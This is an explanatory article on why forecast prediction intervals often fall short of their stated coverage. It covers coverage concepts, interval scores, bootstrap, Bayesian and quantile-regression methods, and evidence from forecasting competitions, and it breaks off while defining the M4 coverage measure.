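# Why forecast intervals miss their stated coverage, and the distribution-free methods that repair them

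## What does a 90% forecast interval promise?

A prediction interval is a range that a forecaster states in advance and that should contain a future value with a given probability. Forecasters use such ranges for temperature, rainfall, disease case counts and product demand. A manufacturer might forecast next quarter's sales at 1,000 units, with a 90% interval from 850 to 1,150. Chatfield (1998), in *Prediction Intervals*, describes a sales manager who would rather have one target figure but risks either paying for unsold stock or losing profit when stock runs out. An interval helps the manager weigh these risks if the 90% is accurate, but often it isn't. Textbook intervals tend to be too narrow, partly because their formulas treat a fitted model as the true one. Statisticians have since developed other methods, most notably conformal prediction, that set the width from the ranks of past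 errors and guarantee coverage under much weaker assumptions.

The 150 units on either side of the sales forecast would usually come from a formula. If forecast errors follow a normal curve centered on zero with a standard deviation of 91 units, 90% of them lie within 1.645 standard deviations of zero, or about 150 units.

Some textbooks call this range a confidence interval, but Chatfield prefers to keep that name for a range that estimates a fixed but unknown quantity, such as the firm's average quarterly sales. Next quarter's sales are still a random variable when the forecaster makes the forecast, so the probability statement is of a different kind. With 100 independent past quarters and the same standard deviation of 91, a 90% confidence interval for the average extends only 15 units either way, while a 90% prediction interval for the next quarter extends 150. More data would shrink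 the confidence interval towards zero width, but the prediction interval would still extend about 150 units either way because sales vary from quarter to quarter.

### Coverage averaged over what?

Nominal coverage is the stated share of outcomes that should fall inside the intervals. It is written 1 − α, where α is the stated share of misses, so α is 0.1 for a 90% interval. Whether actual coverage matches nominal coverage depends on what we average over. The invented record below shows three sets of 90% intervals for the same 100 quarters, 80 of them calm and 20 turbulent.

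| Intervals | Calm quarters | Turbulent quarters | All quarters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed width | 78 hits, 2 misses (97.5%) | 12 hits, 8 misses (60%) | 90% |
| Width adapts to the market | 72 hits, 8 misses (90%) | 18 hits, 2 misses (90%) | 90% |
| Fixed width, calibrated on quiet years | 74 hits, 6 misses (92.5%) | 10 hits, 10 misses (50%) | 84% |

The last column gives long-run coverage, the share of outcomes that fall inside their intervals along one sequence of forecasts. It can be found by counting, without a probability model. Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2024), in the textbook draft *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*, treat it as about the best one can hope for when the data may change in arbitrary ways.

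The middle columns show conditional coverage, the probability of a hit given what the forecaster knows when making the forecast, which here is the state of the market. The fixed-width interval has 60% coverage in turbulent quarters and 97.5% in calm ones, so its overall coverage is 0.8 × 97.5% + 0.2 × 60% = 90%. Correct conditional coverage in every state implies correct overall coverage, but the reverse does not hold. Christoffersen (1998), in *Evaluating interval forecasts*, complained that most of the literature assumed errors of constant spread even where this was clearly false, and then tested only the overall rate. He built a framework for conditional evaluation and applied it to exchange-rate forecasts. Conditional coverage is probably what most users have in mind when they read "90%", but it is also the hardest property to guarantee.

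The forecasters in the first and third rows follow the same recipe but use different calibration sets. A calibration set consists of past observations that were not used to fit the forecaster, and the forecaster's errors on them set the width of its intervals. The third row's calibration set happened to come from quiet years, so the intervals are too narrow. If these intervals would also cover 84% of outcomes over an endless run of similar quarters, then 84% is their realised coverage, which is the coverage that results from one particular calibration set.

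Marginal coverage, also called unconditional coverage, averages over all the calibration sets that chance might have supplied, as well as over future cases. Most formal guarantees concern this quantity. For a future value Y and an interval C they state that

P(Y ∈ C) ≥ 1 − α,

where both Y and C are random, C because it depends on the past sample. A recipe can satisfy this at 90% and still leave one unlucky user at 84%, as long as others do better than 90%.

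If a forecaster takes the 90th smallest of 99 past absolute errors as the half-width, and the errors are independent draws from one continuous distribution, marginal coverage is exactly 90%. Realised coverage varies from one calibration set to the next, so an unlucky user gets less than 90%. Angelopoulos and colleagues show that realised coverage follows a Beta distribution with variance α(1 − α)/(n + 2), where n is the number of calibration errors. Its standard deviation is 3 percentage points for 99 errors and just under 1 point for 999.

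### What a guarantee assumes

A finite-sample guarantee holds for the number of observations at hand, whether that is 20 or 20,000. An asymptotic guarantee establishes only that coverage approaches 1 − α as the sample grows without limit, and does not establish how close coverage is at 20. In a simple case, quarterly sales are independent and normally distributed with no trend, and a forecaster estimates their mean and standard deviation from past quarters. An interval extending 1.645 estimated standard deviations either side of the estimated mean has coverage that approaches 90% as the number of past quarters grows, but coverage is 89.5% with 100 past quarters and 85% with ten.

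Using a larger multiplier from Student's t distribution corrects this exactly, giving 90% coverage at every sample size. For ten observations, the multiplier is 1.92 instead of 1.645 once it also allows for the error in the mean. But this correction is parametric. It assumes a normal distribution, and the guarantee fails if sales are skewed or heavy-tailed. A distribution-free guarantee holds whatever the shape of the distribution, so the t interval's guarantee is finite-sample but not distribution-free. Conformal prediction's guarantee is both. As Angelopoulos and colleagues stress, it doesn't assume that the fitted model is good, though a poor model makes the intervals wide.

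Distribution-free does not mean free of assumptions, however. The usual requirement is exchangeability: the joint distribution of the observations stays the same when one reorders them. For three observations this means that

(Z₁, Z₂, Z₃), (Z₁, Z₃, Z₂), (Z₂, Z₁, Z₃), (Z₂, Z₃, Z₁), (Z₃, Z₁, Z₂) and (Z₃, Z₂, Z₁)

all have one and the same joint distribution. If the three values turn out to be 940, 1,000 and 1,070, each of the six orders was equally likely, and the largest value had one chance in three of coming last. Independent draws from a single distribution are exchangeable. So are some dependent ones. Draw three numbered tickets from a hat without putting any back, and the first two determine the third completely, yet every order remains equally likely.

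A trend breaks exchangeability. Suppose sales rise by 50 units a quarter, with random variation of at most 20 units either way. Sales are then at least 10 units higher each quarter than in the one before, so the rising order of three quarters has probability one and the other five orders have probability zero. If a forecaster sets the upper limit for the third quarter at the higher of the first two figures, sales would exceed it one time in three under exchangeability, but with this trend they always exceed it. Angelopoulos and colleagues use the same fact to build a running test, in which evidence against exchangeability grows as new values keep ranking above most of the earlier ones.

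A forecaster who knows the sales trend can subtract it. If the remaining variation is independent from quarter to quarter, the forecast errors are exchangeable even though sales are not, which is one reason to work with errors instead of raw figures. But the errors aren't exchangeable when turbulent quarters come in clusters, because large errors then occur next to other large errors, and shuffling them would change their joint distribution.

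### How to judge a set of intervals

The obvious check is to count. For T past forecasts with lower limits l, upper limits u and outcomes y, empirical coverage is

ĉ = (number of forecasts with l ≤ y ≤ u) / T.

If the trials are independent and each has probability c of a hit, the standard error of this share is √(c(1 − c)/T). At 90% and 100 forecasts, that is √(0.9 × 0.1/100) = 0.03, or 3 percentage points. Intervals with true coverage of 90% will therefore often show anything from 84% to 96%, and the 84% in the third row of the table is at about the limit of what chance could explain. Cutting the standard error to 1 point takes 900 forecasts, or 225 years of quarterly sales forecasts.

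Even that calculation is optimistic, for two reasons. Misses that cluster in time carry less information than independent ones, so the true uncertainty is usually larger. The calculation also assumes that the probability of a hit is exactly 90%, but the realised coverage of an interval calibrated on 99 errors itself varies with a standard deviation of 3 points. When this variation is combined with the sampling variation, the hit rate over 100 new independent forecasts has a standard deviation of 4.2 points around 90%.

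An overall hit rate also doesn't show which side the misses fall on. In *Assessing the conditional calibration of interval forecasts using decompositions of the interval score*, Allen, Burnello and Ziegel (2025) therefore require a central 90% interval to have 5% of outcomes below it and 5% above. If all the misses are above the interval, the manufacturer has empty shelves one quarter in ten and never a surplus.

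A more basic weakness is that coverage does not measure width. A forecaster could ignore the data and roll a ten-sided die, giving an interval from minus infinity to plus infinity on nine faces and an empty interval on the tenth. This covers exactly 90% of outcomes. It even has perfect conditional coverage, because the die has the same odds in calm and turbulent quarters. Angelopoulos and colleagues use this construction as their example of a valid but completely uninformative answer.

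The standard remedy is the interval score, which Robert Winkler proposed in 1972 and which many people call the Winkler score. For an interval from l to u and an outcome y it equals

(u − l) + (2/α)(l − y) if y falls below l,
(u − l) + (2/α)(y − u) if y falls above u,

and simply the width u − l if y falls inside. Lower is better. At 90% the factor 2/α is 20. If sales come in at 1,170, the interval from 850 to 1,150 misses by 20 units and scores 300 + 20 × 20 = 700, while a wider interval from 800 to 1,200 scores 400. If sales come in at 1,100, the scores are 300 and 400, and the narrower interval wins. The forecaster with the die has an infinite average score.

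With the factor 2/α, a forecaster gets the best expected score for a 90% interval by reporting the 5% and 95% points of the distribution that he or she believes in. Raising the upper limit by one unit adds one unit of width, and it reduces the penalty by 2/α units if the outcome lies above the limit. These two effects balance on average when the probability of an outcome above the limit is α/2, which is 5% for a 90% interval. The same argument applies to the lower limit. Bracher, Ray and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating epidemic forecasts in an interval format*, recommended the score, averaged over several nominal levels, for the COVID-19 Forecast Hub, where teams submitted their predictions as sets of intervals. They liked that the score splits into a width and separate penalties for outcomes below and above the interval, which show whether a team habitually predicts too high or too low.

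The score also distinguishes the first two rows of the table, which have the same overall coverage. Suppose sales are normally distributed around 1,000, with a standard deviation of 91 in calm quarters and 243 in turbulent ones. The hit rates in those two rows then correspond to a fixed interval of 1,000 ± 204 and one that switches between ± 150 and ± 400. Their average widths are nearly identical, at 408 and 400 units, but their expected interval scores are 638 and 501. The fixed interval scores worse because outcomes in turbulent quarters land far outside it, and the penalty grows with the distance.

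Allen and colleagues break the expected score down further, into the inherent uncertainty of the outcome, minus a term for discrimination (how well the intervals distinguish situations), plus a term for miscalibration. They measure calibration conditionally on the interval. Across all the occasions when the forecaster issues a particular range, 5% of outcomes should fall below it and 5% above. The fixed interval is perfectly calibrated by that standard, because it never changes and its overall rates are right, so its score of 638 consists only of the uncertainty term. The adaptive interval is equally well calibrated, and its 137-point advantage comes entirely from discrimination. Intervals can therefore pass this conditional check and still have 60% coverage in a turbulent quarter, if they don't adjust for turbulence.

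## Why do textbook intervals miss their stated coverage?

Textbook intervals mostly come from one formula. For a value h steps ahead, the interval is

ŷ(h) ± z √V(h),

where ŷ(h) is the point forecast, V(h) is the variance of the h-step forecast error, and z is a percentage point of the standard normal curve (1.96 for 95%). A fitted model supplies the forecast and the variance. Hitchcock, in *STAT 520*, a set of lecture slides, forecasts an average temperature of 68.3 degrees for Dubuque in June 1976. The estimated standard deviation of the noise is 3.7 degrees, so the 95% interval is 68.3 ± 1.96 × 3.7, or 61.05 to 75.55.

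The variance usually grows with the horizon because errors accumulate. In a first-order autoregression, each value is φ times the previous one plus a new random error with variance σ², and

V(h) = σ²(1 + φ² + φ⁴ + … + φ²ʰ⁻²).

This is the error variance for a forecaster who knows φ and σ. In practice, forecasters estimate both from past data and put the estimates into the formula, which gives the plug-in interval. The *Forecasting* chapter of the textbook *Time Series Analysis* proceeds "as if the model were known exactly", on the grounds that estimation errors matter little unless the sample is small.

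Besides treating the parameter values as known, the formula assumes that the forecaster has the right model, that the errors are normal, that the future values of any other variables in the model are known, and that the process will not change. Chatfield attributes the narrowness of intervals to failures of these assumptions. According to R-bloggers' *Prediction intervals too narrow* (2014), time series intervals generally account for the random error term but no other source of uncertainty.

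### Gaps that shrink as data accumulate

The previous section's example of independent, normally distributed sales shows how estimated parameters cost coverage. At 95%, a forecaster with n observations issues x̄ ± 1.96s, where x̄ is their mean and s their standard deviation. The next value differs from x̄ by an error with variance σ²(1 + 1/n), where the σ² comes from the new value and the σ²/n from the estimated mean. Dividing this error by s√(1 + 1/n) gives a quantity T that follows Student's t distribution with n − 1 degrees of freedom. The interval therefore contains the next value exactly when

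|T| ≤ 1.96/√(1 + 1/n).

For ten observations the right-hand side is 1.869, and a t variable with nine degrees of freedom stays within that limit 90.6% of the time.

| Observations | Coverage of x̄ ± 1.96s | Multiple of s that gives 95% |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90.6% | 2.37 |
| 30 | 93.6% | 2.08 |
| 100 | 94.6% | 1.99 |

Most of the lost coverage comes from using s to estimate σ. If the forecaster knew σ and had to estimate only the mean, coverage with ten observations would be 93.8%. Overestimates of σ don't make up for underestimates, because an interval 20% too narrow loses 6.7 points of coverage, falling to 88.3%, while one 20% too wide gains only 3.1.

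The last column of the table gives the t correction from the previous section, whose general form is

x̄ ± t s √(1 + 1/n),

with t the 97.5% point of Student's distribution with n − 1 degrees of freedom. It is exact, but only for normal data.

Without the repair, the shortfall is roughly 0.39/n, so ten times as much data reduces it to about a tenth. *Methods to Compute Prediction Intervals* (Tian, Nordman and Meeker, 2020) reviews results showing that the coverage error of plug-in intervals is of order 1/n under fairly general conditions. Chatfield thinks this effect usually matters less than the others on his list, except in series shorter than about 50 observations, especially when the model has many parameters and the forecast horizon is long.

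A random walk with drift shows why long horizons are a problem. Each value equals the previous one plus a constant drift c and a normal error with variance σ². The forecaster estimates c by the average of n past changes, which has variance σ²/n. An h-step forecast adds this estimate h times, so the error in the drift is multiplied by h and its variance by h². Together with the h future errors this gives

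hσ² + h²σ²/n = hσ²(1 + h/n).

The plug-in formula includes only hσ². With n = 50 and h = 40, the true variance is 1.8 times as large, so the 95% interval extends 1.96/√1.8 = 1.46 true standard deviations on either side and covers 85.6% of outcomes. Estimating σ as well lowers coverage to about 85%. One step ahead, error in the drift estimate lowers coverage only to 94.8%.

An R-bloggers post illustrates the effect with a simulated series of 50 values whose errors have a standard deviation of 4, forecast 40 steps ahead. By the formulas above, the plug-in limits at the last step lie about 50 units on either side of the forecast, and limits that allow for uncertainty in the drift lie about 67 units away. When the post appeared, two functions in the same R forecasting package could give different intervals for the same model, because one ignored the uncertainty in the drift and the other included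 it.

### Choosing the model on the same data

Forecasters rarely know the form of the model in advance. They try several models, keep the one that fits best, and compute the interval as if they had never considered the others. But the chosen model's good fit is partly luck, so its residuals understate future errors.

Draper (1995), in *Assessment and Propagation of Model Uncertainty*, describes a simulation in which Adams tried 114 strategies for building a regression on data whose predictors were unrelated to the outcome. The p-value, the probability of getting a fit at least that good by chance, should have averaged 0.5. For every strategy that used either of two common variable-selection procedures, it averaged below 0.01.

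In linear regression, many analysts choose the sub-model that minimizes the Akaike information criterion (AIC), which rewards fit and penalizes extra parameters. Intervals computed from that sub-model tend to be shorter than those from the true model and to fall short of their stated coverage. *On overfitting and post-selection uncertainty assessments* (Hong, 2017) attributes this to overfitting, because the choice of sub-model depends on the data and the classical formula ignores that dependence.

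*Why time series forecasts prediction intervals aren't as good as we'd hope* (freerangestats.info, 2016) uses a simulation to separate the undercoverage caused by choosing a model from that caused by estimating its parameters. The simulation uses ARIMA models, for which the analyst chooses how many times to difference the series and how many past values and past errors to include. It generated 10,000 series of 100 values from one ARIMA model, fitted the first 90 values of each and forecast the last ten. The 80% and 95% intervals covered only slightly less than they should when the software was given the correct specification. Coverage was noticeably lower when the software had to choose the specification itself, and it fell further at longer horizons. The post's author suspects the choice of differencing in particular.

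The variance formula supports that suspicion. If φ is 0.9, V(h) never exceeds 5.3σ² at any horizon, but if φ is 1, the series is a random walk, which needs differencing, and V(h) reaches 40σ² at 40 steps. With a short record, the two can easily be indistinguishable. Chatfield describes a series that a stationary and a non-stationary model both fitted plausibly. The non-stationary model gave much wider intervals, which turned out to be more realistic. The difference in width was far larger than parameter uncertainty could explain.

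Flexible models make the problem worse. Chatfield and a colleague fitted neural networks to a series of airline data and found that the standard deviation of one-step errors was about twice as large on new data as on the training data. The ratio was larger for networks with more parameters. If the errors are normal, a twofold ratio means that a nominal 95% interval based on the standard deviation of the training errors would cover about 67% of new outcomes.

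More data closes this gap only if the candidate models include a correct one. *Post-model-selection prediction for GLM's* (2023) proposes intervals for generalized linear models (regressions for outcomes such as counts and yes-or-no responses) that account for the rule used to select variables. The coverage of these intervals is also correct only in the limit of large samples.

### Gaps that more data cannot close

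Suppose outcomes follow an exponential distribution with mean 1 and standard deviation 1, as waiting times often do. The forecaster knows both figures exactly but uses the normal formula, so the 95% interval runs from 1 − 1.96 = −0.96 to 1 + 1.96 = 2.96. Waiting times are never negative, so no outcome falls below the interval, while e^(−2.96), or 5.2%, of outcomes fall above it. Total coverage is 94.8%, so counting hits would not reveal a problem, but outcomes exceed the upper limit about twice as often as the intended 2.5%. The correct central interval runs from 0.03 to 3.69 and is narrower than the normal one.

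The close match at 95% is a coincidence. For the same outcomes, the normal 90% band covers 92.9%, and the 99% band covers 97.2%, so it misses nearly three times as many outcomes as it should. Chatfield prefers 90% or 80% intervals to 95% ones because they depend less on the tails of the distribution. Using these lower levels protects against undercoverage here, but the stated coverage is still inaccurate, since the 80% band covers 89.8%.

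*Bootstrap prediction intervals for single period regression forecasts* (2002) tested the standard regression formula on several non-normal error distributions and found that the degree of failure increased with sample size. Taking logarithms often makes skewed errors more symmetric, and the standard formula works on the logarithms if their errors are normal. Chatfield points out that the limits of the resulting interval convert back to the original units without loss of coverage.

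Coverage also falls short when a model's inputs must themselves be forecast. Suppose the manufacturer from the previous section finds that sales rise by 20 units for each degree of temperature, and that sales vary around this relationship with a standard deviation of 91 units. A 90% interval of ± 150 is right if the manufacturer knows next quarter's temperature. If the manufacturer instead uses a temperature forecast with a standard error of 3 degrees, the forecast adds an independent error with a standard deviation of 60 units. The combined standard deviation is √(91² + 60²) = 109, and coverage falls to 83%. A longer sales record would not help, because the added error comes from the temperature forecast. Chatfield considers this part of the reason that models with several variables do not necessarily forecast better than models that use only the past of one series.

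Finally, the process generating the data may change. Chatfield's examples are the 1973 oil crisis and the 1990 Gulf War, which abruptly shifted many economic series. Past data contain little information about future breaks, and he doubts that any method of computing intervals succeeds when one occurs.

### Why a plug-in formula cannot carry a guarantee

Even with the right model and normal errors, there is a difficulty in principle. Tian and colleagues write the coverage of a plug-in bound for independent data as

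1 − α + c(θ)/n + smaller terms,

where θ stands for the unknown parameters. The function c depends on the bias and variance of the estimates and on how sharply coverage responds to errors in them.

In the independent normal example, c is about −0.39 for every mean and standard deviation, because the distribution of T doesn't depend on either. Statisticians call such a quantity a pivot, and it makes an exact correction possible. The random walk with drift also has a pivot, so replacing 1.96 with the t value and multiplying the standard deviation by √(1 + h/n) restores exactly 95% coverage.

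An autoregression generally has no such pivot. When the series has a known mean of zero, error in the estimate of φ adds, to a first approximation, h²φ²ʰ⁻²σ²/n to the variance of an h-step forecast. With 50 observations and a horizon of ten steps, this raises the variance by about 6% if φ is 0.9 and by almost nothing if φ is 0.5. How much to widen the interval therefore depends on φ, which the forecaster doesn't know. Estimating the correction from the data reduces the error, but the remaining error also depends on φ. A finite-sample guarantee would have to hold for every value of φ that could have produced the data.

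The uncertainty can be much larger than 6%. Smith and Jarvis (2015), in *Prediction Intervals with ARIMA Processes*, consider a record that has oscillated within a narrow range. A fitted model may show the series returning quickly to the middle of that range, but a process drifting slowly towards a distant value could explain the record almost as well. They find that intervals allowing for parameter error can be far wider than the usual ones, and warn that actuaries who rely on the usual ones may understate the risk of some investment strategies.

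In some problems, the plug-in interval misses its stated coverage even as the sample grows without limit. *Predicting the Number of Future Events* (2020) proves this for within-sample prediction, such as forecasting how many of the machines now in service will fail next year. With n machines, chance alone makes the count vary by an amount proportional to √n. The estimated failure probability is off by an amount proportional to 1/√n, and multiplying it by n to forecast the count makes that error proportional to √n as well, so estimation error never becomes negligible relative to the chance variation.

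### Bootstrap intervals

The t correction accounts for the uncertainty in estimated parameters in regression and a few other simple cases. Some textbooks also use t values in the general forecasting formula, but Chatfield objects that no general theory supports this and that it makes little difference for series longer than about 20 observations.

Bootstrap methods use simulation where the theory is missing. The simplest version keeps the fitted model and draws future errors at random from its residuals instead of from a normal curve, which accounts for skewness and heavy tails. To account for uncertainty in the estimated parameters as well, the forecaster must generate artificial past series, refit the model to each one, and measure how much the forecasts vary.

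With time series, each artificial past would end at a different value, but the forecaster needs forecasts that start from the last value of the real series. Thombs and Schucany (1990), in *Bootstrap Prediction Intervals for Autoregression*, solved this problem by running the model backward in time. They start from the last observed values and generate the earlier ones with resampled residuals, so every artificial series ends with the same values as the real one. The forecaster then re-estimates the model on each series, simulates the future, and takes the interval from the percentiles of the simulated values. The method doesn't assume normality, but it does assume a stationary autoregression of known order.

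How the forecaster uses the simulations also matters. One way is to average the forecast distribution over the refitted parameters. Tian and colleagues show that this direct bootstrap still has a coverage error of order 1/n, the same rate as the plug-in interval. The calibrated bootstrap, which Beran proposed in 1990, instead measures how badly the plug-in limit performs and adjusts its level:

1. Generate an artificial sample and an artificial future value from the fitted model.
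2. Refit the model to the artificial sample.
3. Record the percentile at which the artificial future value falls in the refitted forecast distribution.
4. Repeat many times and find the level below which 97.5% of these percentiles lie.
5. Use that level in place of 97.5% for the real upper limit, and treat the lower limit in the same way.

With ten normal observations, this means using the 99.1% point of the fitted curve instead of the 97.5% point, which reproduces the t correction. Tian and colleagues prove that the method is exact for location-scale families, whose members differ only in center and spread, when the sample is complete. In other regular problems, its error is of order 1/n². These results all assume that the data come from the chosen family.

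Bootstrap intervals can still be too narrow. Least-squares residuals tend to be smaller than the true errors because the model was fitted to the same data. *Bootstrap Prediction Inference of Non-linear Autoregressive Models* (2023) recommends computing each residual from a model fitted without that observation, which typically improves coverage in small samples and makes no difference in large ones. *Bootstrapping prediction intervals for autoregressive models* (Clements and Taylor, 2001) uses the bootstrap both to build intervals and to reduce the small-sample bias in the estimated coefficients. Chatfield cites a study of growth curves in which the bootstrap intervals were "far too narrow", and remarks that practitioners tend to suppress such results.

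A wrong model can also make bootstrap intervals miss their stated coverage. *Predictive inference for discrete-valued time series* (2025) puts 95% intervals around predicted probabilities for series of counts. Coverage was systematically too low when a deliberately wrong model generated the bootstrap's artificial series. With a non-parametric method generating them instead, coverage approached 95% as the sample grew, even though the forecasts still came from the wrong model. The non-parametric method had essentially no disadvantage when the model was right.

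In *Bootstrap prediction intervals with asymptotic conditional validity and unconditional guarantees*, Zhang and Politis (2020) show that the usual residual bootstrap interval in a linear model has realised coverage below the nominal level about half the time. Their alternative algorithm controls how often this happens, but only asymptotically.

### Bayesian intervals and model averaging

A Bayesian forecaster starts with a prior distribution for the parameters, updates it with the data, and averages the forecast distribution over the parameter values that remain plausible, so the interval accounts for parameter uncertainty. For complete samples from a location-scale family, Tian and colleagues prove that the prior 1/σ gives exact coverage at every sample size. With other priors or models, coverage can differ from the stated level.

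Snyder, Ord and Koehler (1997), in *Prediction Intervals for ARIMA Models*, tested a Bayesian simulation on the Holt-Winters method, a forecasting technique that tracks level, trend and season. They drew the error variance and smoothing parameters from approximate distributions around their estimates, simulated the future for each draw, and took the interval from the simulated values. For series of 16 quarters, plug-in intervals reached on average 68% of their nominal coverage and the Bayesian ones 89%. For 72 quarters, they reached 92% and 95%. The Bayesian intervals removed most, but not all, of the shortfall in the shorter series. The forecaster had the right model in all these tests, which is a considerable advantage.

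Bayesian model averaging extends the idea to the choice of model. Each candidate i receives a probability πᵢ and has a forecast mean μᵢ and variance σᵢ². The variance of the combined forecast is

Σ πᵢσᵢ² + Σ πᵢ(μᵢ − μ)²,

where μ is the weighted average of the means. The plug-in approach keeps one model and sets the second term, the disagreement between models, to zero.

Draper illustrates the consequences with a forecast of oil prices. In 1980, 43 economists and energy experts at Stanford's Energy Modeling Forum ran ten econometric models under 12 scenarios for supply, demand and growth. Under the "reference" scenario, the average forecast for 1986 was about $39 a barrel, and the spread between the models implied a 90% interval of $27 to $51. The actual price in 1986 was about $13. Other forecasters at the time had produced similar figures, and according to one estimate Draper cites, governments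 and companies invested $500 billion based on such forecasts.

Draper recalculated the interval with all 12 scenarios. He gave the reference scenario a probability of 0.32 and divided the rest among the other 11. He also added a random error to each model's forecast, because the group had not estimated one. The new 90% interval ran from $20 to $92. About 40% of the variance came from differences between scenarios, 40% from differences between models and 20% from random error within a model. A plug-in interval from a single model and scenario would have included only the random error.

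The wider interval still missed the price of $13. Even a 98% interval would have missed it, because the new distribution's 1% point was $14. Draper claims only that the distribution made such a price conceivable, and that decision makers who had seen it would have hedged more. He set the scenario probabilities and the size of the random error by judgment, years after the event, although he reports that other choices of probabilities led to similar conclusions. Averaging corrects for overconfidence in one model, but it depends on a list of models and scenarios that includes something close to what happens. Draper considers reserving some probability for "other" but concludes that nobody can say how much to reserve or where to put it.

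### Quantile regression

Quantile regression estimates the limits of the interval directly. To find an upper limit that 95% of outcomes should stay below, it fits a line to past data, penalizing each outcome above the line by 0.95 times its distance and each outcome below by 0.05 times its distance. The line with the smallest total penalty has about 95% of the past outcomes below it. A second line, with about 5% of them below it, gives the lower limit. The method doesn't assume a normal distribution, and the interval's width can vary with the predictors, so it can handle both the skewed outcomes and the turbulent quarters that a fixed-width normal interval handles poorly.

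Its coverage is right in the limit, if the true quantiles are linear in the predictors and the number of predictors d stays fixed while n grows. Bai, Mei and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding the Under-Coverage Bias in Uncertainty Estimation*, studied what happens when d is a small but fixed fraction of n. They proved that for normally distributed predictors and a correct linear model, an upper limit at level τ covers approximately

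τ − (τ − ½) d/n,

whatever the distribution of the errors. With ten observations per predictor, a 90% upper limit covers about 86%. For a 90% interval made from the 5% and 95% lines, the same formula removes 4.5 points at each end and leaves 81%.

The bias comes mainly from error in the slopes, which always lowers coverage. Error in the intercept can raise or lower it, depending on the error distribution. Bai and colleagues show that when there are more predictors than observations and the errors are symmetric, coverage can be close to 50% whatever the stated level.

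*Correcting the Coverage Bias of Quantile Regression* (Gibbs, Cherian and Candès, 2025) reports simulations consistent with this. With 300 observations and one predictor, about 10% of outcomes exceeded a 90% upper limit, as they should. The bias was visible with 15 predictors, and with 90 predictors, outcomes exceeded the limit more than twice as often as intended.

One of several corrections from Gibbs and colleagues sets the fitted level higher than the target. To choose the level, they leave out each observation in turn and check whether the limit fitted to the others covers it. By the formula above, a forecaster with ten observations per predictor would need to fit the 94.4% line to get 90% coverage. Adjusting the level alone worked up to about one predictor per ten observations, and with more predictors they also had to shrink the slopes towards zero. Their theory lets d grow in proportion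 to n, which is closer to practice than a fixed d, but it is still asymptotic. Conformalized quantile regression instead shifts the fitted limits by an amount calculated from held-out data. It gives a finite-sample guarantee for exchangeable data but leaves fewer observations for the regression.

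## How far have published intervals missed in practice?

Forecasting competitions offer the broadest evidence on coverage. The organizers withhold the last few values of many real series, so anyone can count how many of those values fall inside a method's intervals. *Confidence intervals. An empirical investigation of the series in the M-competition* (Makridakis et al., 1987) re-examined the 1,001 series from the 1982 M-competition. In the data used to fit each model, about as many observations fell outside the intervals as expected in theory. Among later values, the share outside was much higher for the great majority of series, methods and forecast horizons.

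When an interval's width is based on the spread of the fitted errors, roughly the stated share of those errors must lie inside it. An analyst who checks intervals only against the fitting data will therefore usually see nothing wrong.

Gardner (1988), in *A Simple Method of Computing Prediction Intervals for Time Series Forecasts*, measured the gap between stated and actual coverage for exponential smoothing, a family of methods that give recent values the most weight. He withheld the last 6 values of each annual series, 8 of each quarterly one and 18 of each monthly one. For every horizon he computed the standard deviation of the fitted errors and multiplied it by 1.96 to get a normal 95% interval. He also tried a multiplier of 4.47, based on Chebyshev's inequality. At most 1/k² of any distribution with finite variance lies more than k standard deviations from its mean, and this limit is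 about 0.05 when k is 4.47.

| Withheld values | Normal 95% interval | Chebyshev 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| All 1,001 series, all horizons | 78.2% | 96.4% |
| One step ahead | 86.2% | 98.6% |
| Six steps ahead | 71.8% | 93.3% |
| 20 annual series | 63.3% | 83.3% |
| 23 quarterly series | 71.7% | 95.7% |
| 68 monthly series | 80.3% | 95.9% |
| 17 series with under 20 fitted values | 57.3% | 82.7% |
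| 43 series with over 60 fitted values | 79.8% | 95.4% |

The last five rows come from a sample of 111 series. Coverage was lowest for short series, as expected if estimation error were the cause, but it was still only about 80% for series with more than 60 fitted values. In the previous section's example of independent normal data, estimation error lowers coverage by less than one point at that length, so most of the 15-point shortfall probably had another cause.

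Gardner attributes the shortfall to errors that were larger after the fitting period than within it, often because a trend had changed. In one quarterly series with a drastic change of trend, the normal intervals contained only three of the eight withheld values. If forecast errors were normal, coverage of 78.2% would imply a standard deviation about 1.6 times the fitted one. The Chebyshev intervals would then have covered 99.5% of outcomes, but they covered 96.4%, so a minority of errors must have been much larger than that normal distribution would predict.

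The Chebyshev intervals had close to 95% coverage because their multiplier, which is far too large for most distributions, offset a fitted standard deviation that was too small. Chebyshev's inequality does not guarantee this coverage, since it requires the true standard deviation, and Gardner warns that the method may do less well on other data. The method also makes every interval 2.3 times as wide as the normal one.

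In the full set, coverage of the normal intervals fell to 71.8% at six steps and then rose to 77.2% at seven. The annual series, which had the worst coverage in the smaller sample, have only six withheld values each, so they drop out of the count at the seventh step. The rise therefore doesn't mean that the seventh step is easier to forecast.

Intervals from other methods also fell short of their stated coverage. Gardner cites work by Lusk and Belhadjali on the same 111 series, in which 95% intervals from autoregressive moving-average models contained only about 80% of later observations.

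### From exponential smoothing to the M4 competition

Gardner relied on fitted errors partly because some popular versions of exponential smoothing had no formula for the forecast variance. In *A state space framework for automatic forecasting using exponential smoothing methods*, Hyndman, Koehler and colleagues (2000) addressed this gap by showing that each smoothing method in their taxonomy gives the same forecasts as a state space model, in which unobserved quantities such as the level and trend evolve over time. The model provides prediction intervals, and its likelihood lets software choose among the methods by AIC. They applied the framework to the series from the M-competition and its successor, M3.

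Hyndman recalls in the R-bloggers post on narrow intervals that, even with the better theory, nominal 95% intervals covered only 71% to 87% of withheld values in the 2002 journal version. They missed 13% to 29% of the time, roughly three to six times the intended 5%.

Hyndman attributes the shortfall to sources of uncertainty that the formula leaves out. The figures are consistent with that, but they can't be used to separate the contribution of each source. A poor estimate, a wrong model and a broken trend all make errors larger than the formula allows for, and a hit rate averaged over many series counts the resulting misses together. In a simulation, unlike with real series, the analyst knows the true model and can remove one cause at a time.

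Those results describe the methods of the 1980s and of around 2000. The M4 competition, which ran from January to May 2018, was much larger, and entrants could also submit 95% intervals with their point forecasts. Its 100,000 series comprised 23,000 yearly, 24,000 quarterly, 48,000 monthly, and 5,000 weekly, daily or hourly series (Castle, Doornik and Hendry, 2019, *Some forecasting principles from the M4 competition*). Horizons ran from 6 steps for yearly data to 48 for hourly data. An entrant who submitted a full set of intervals supplied about 1.28 million, two thirds of them for monthly series.

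The organizers evaluated the intervals with the interval score, divided by the typical size of past changes in each series so that series in different units could be averaged. They also published a simpler measure, the absolute coverage difference (ACD), which MOFC's *M4 competition*, the organizers' own page, defines as the absolute difference between a method's coverage and the target of 0.95:

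ACD = |coverage − 0.95|.

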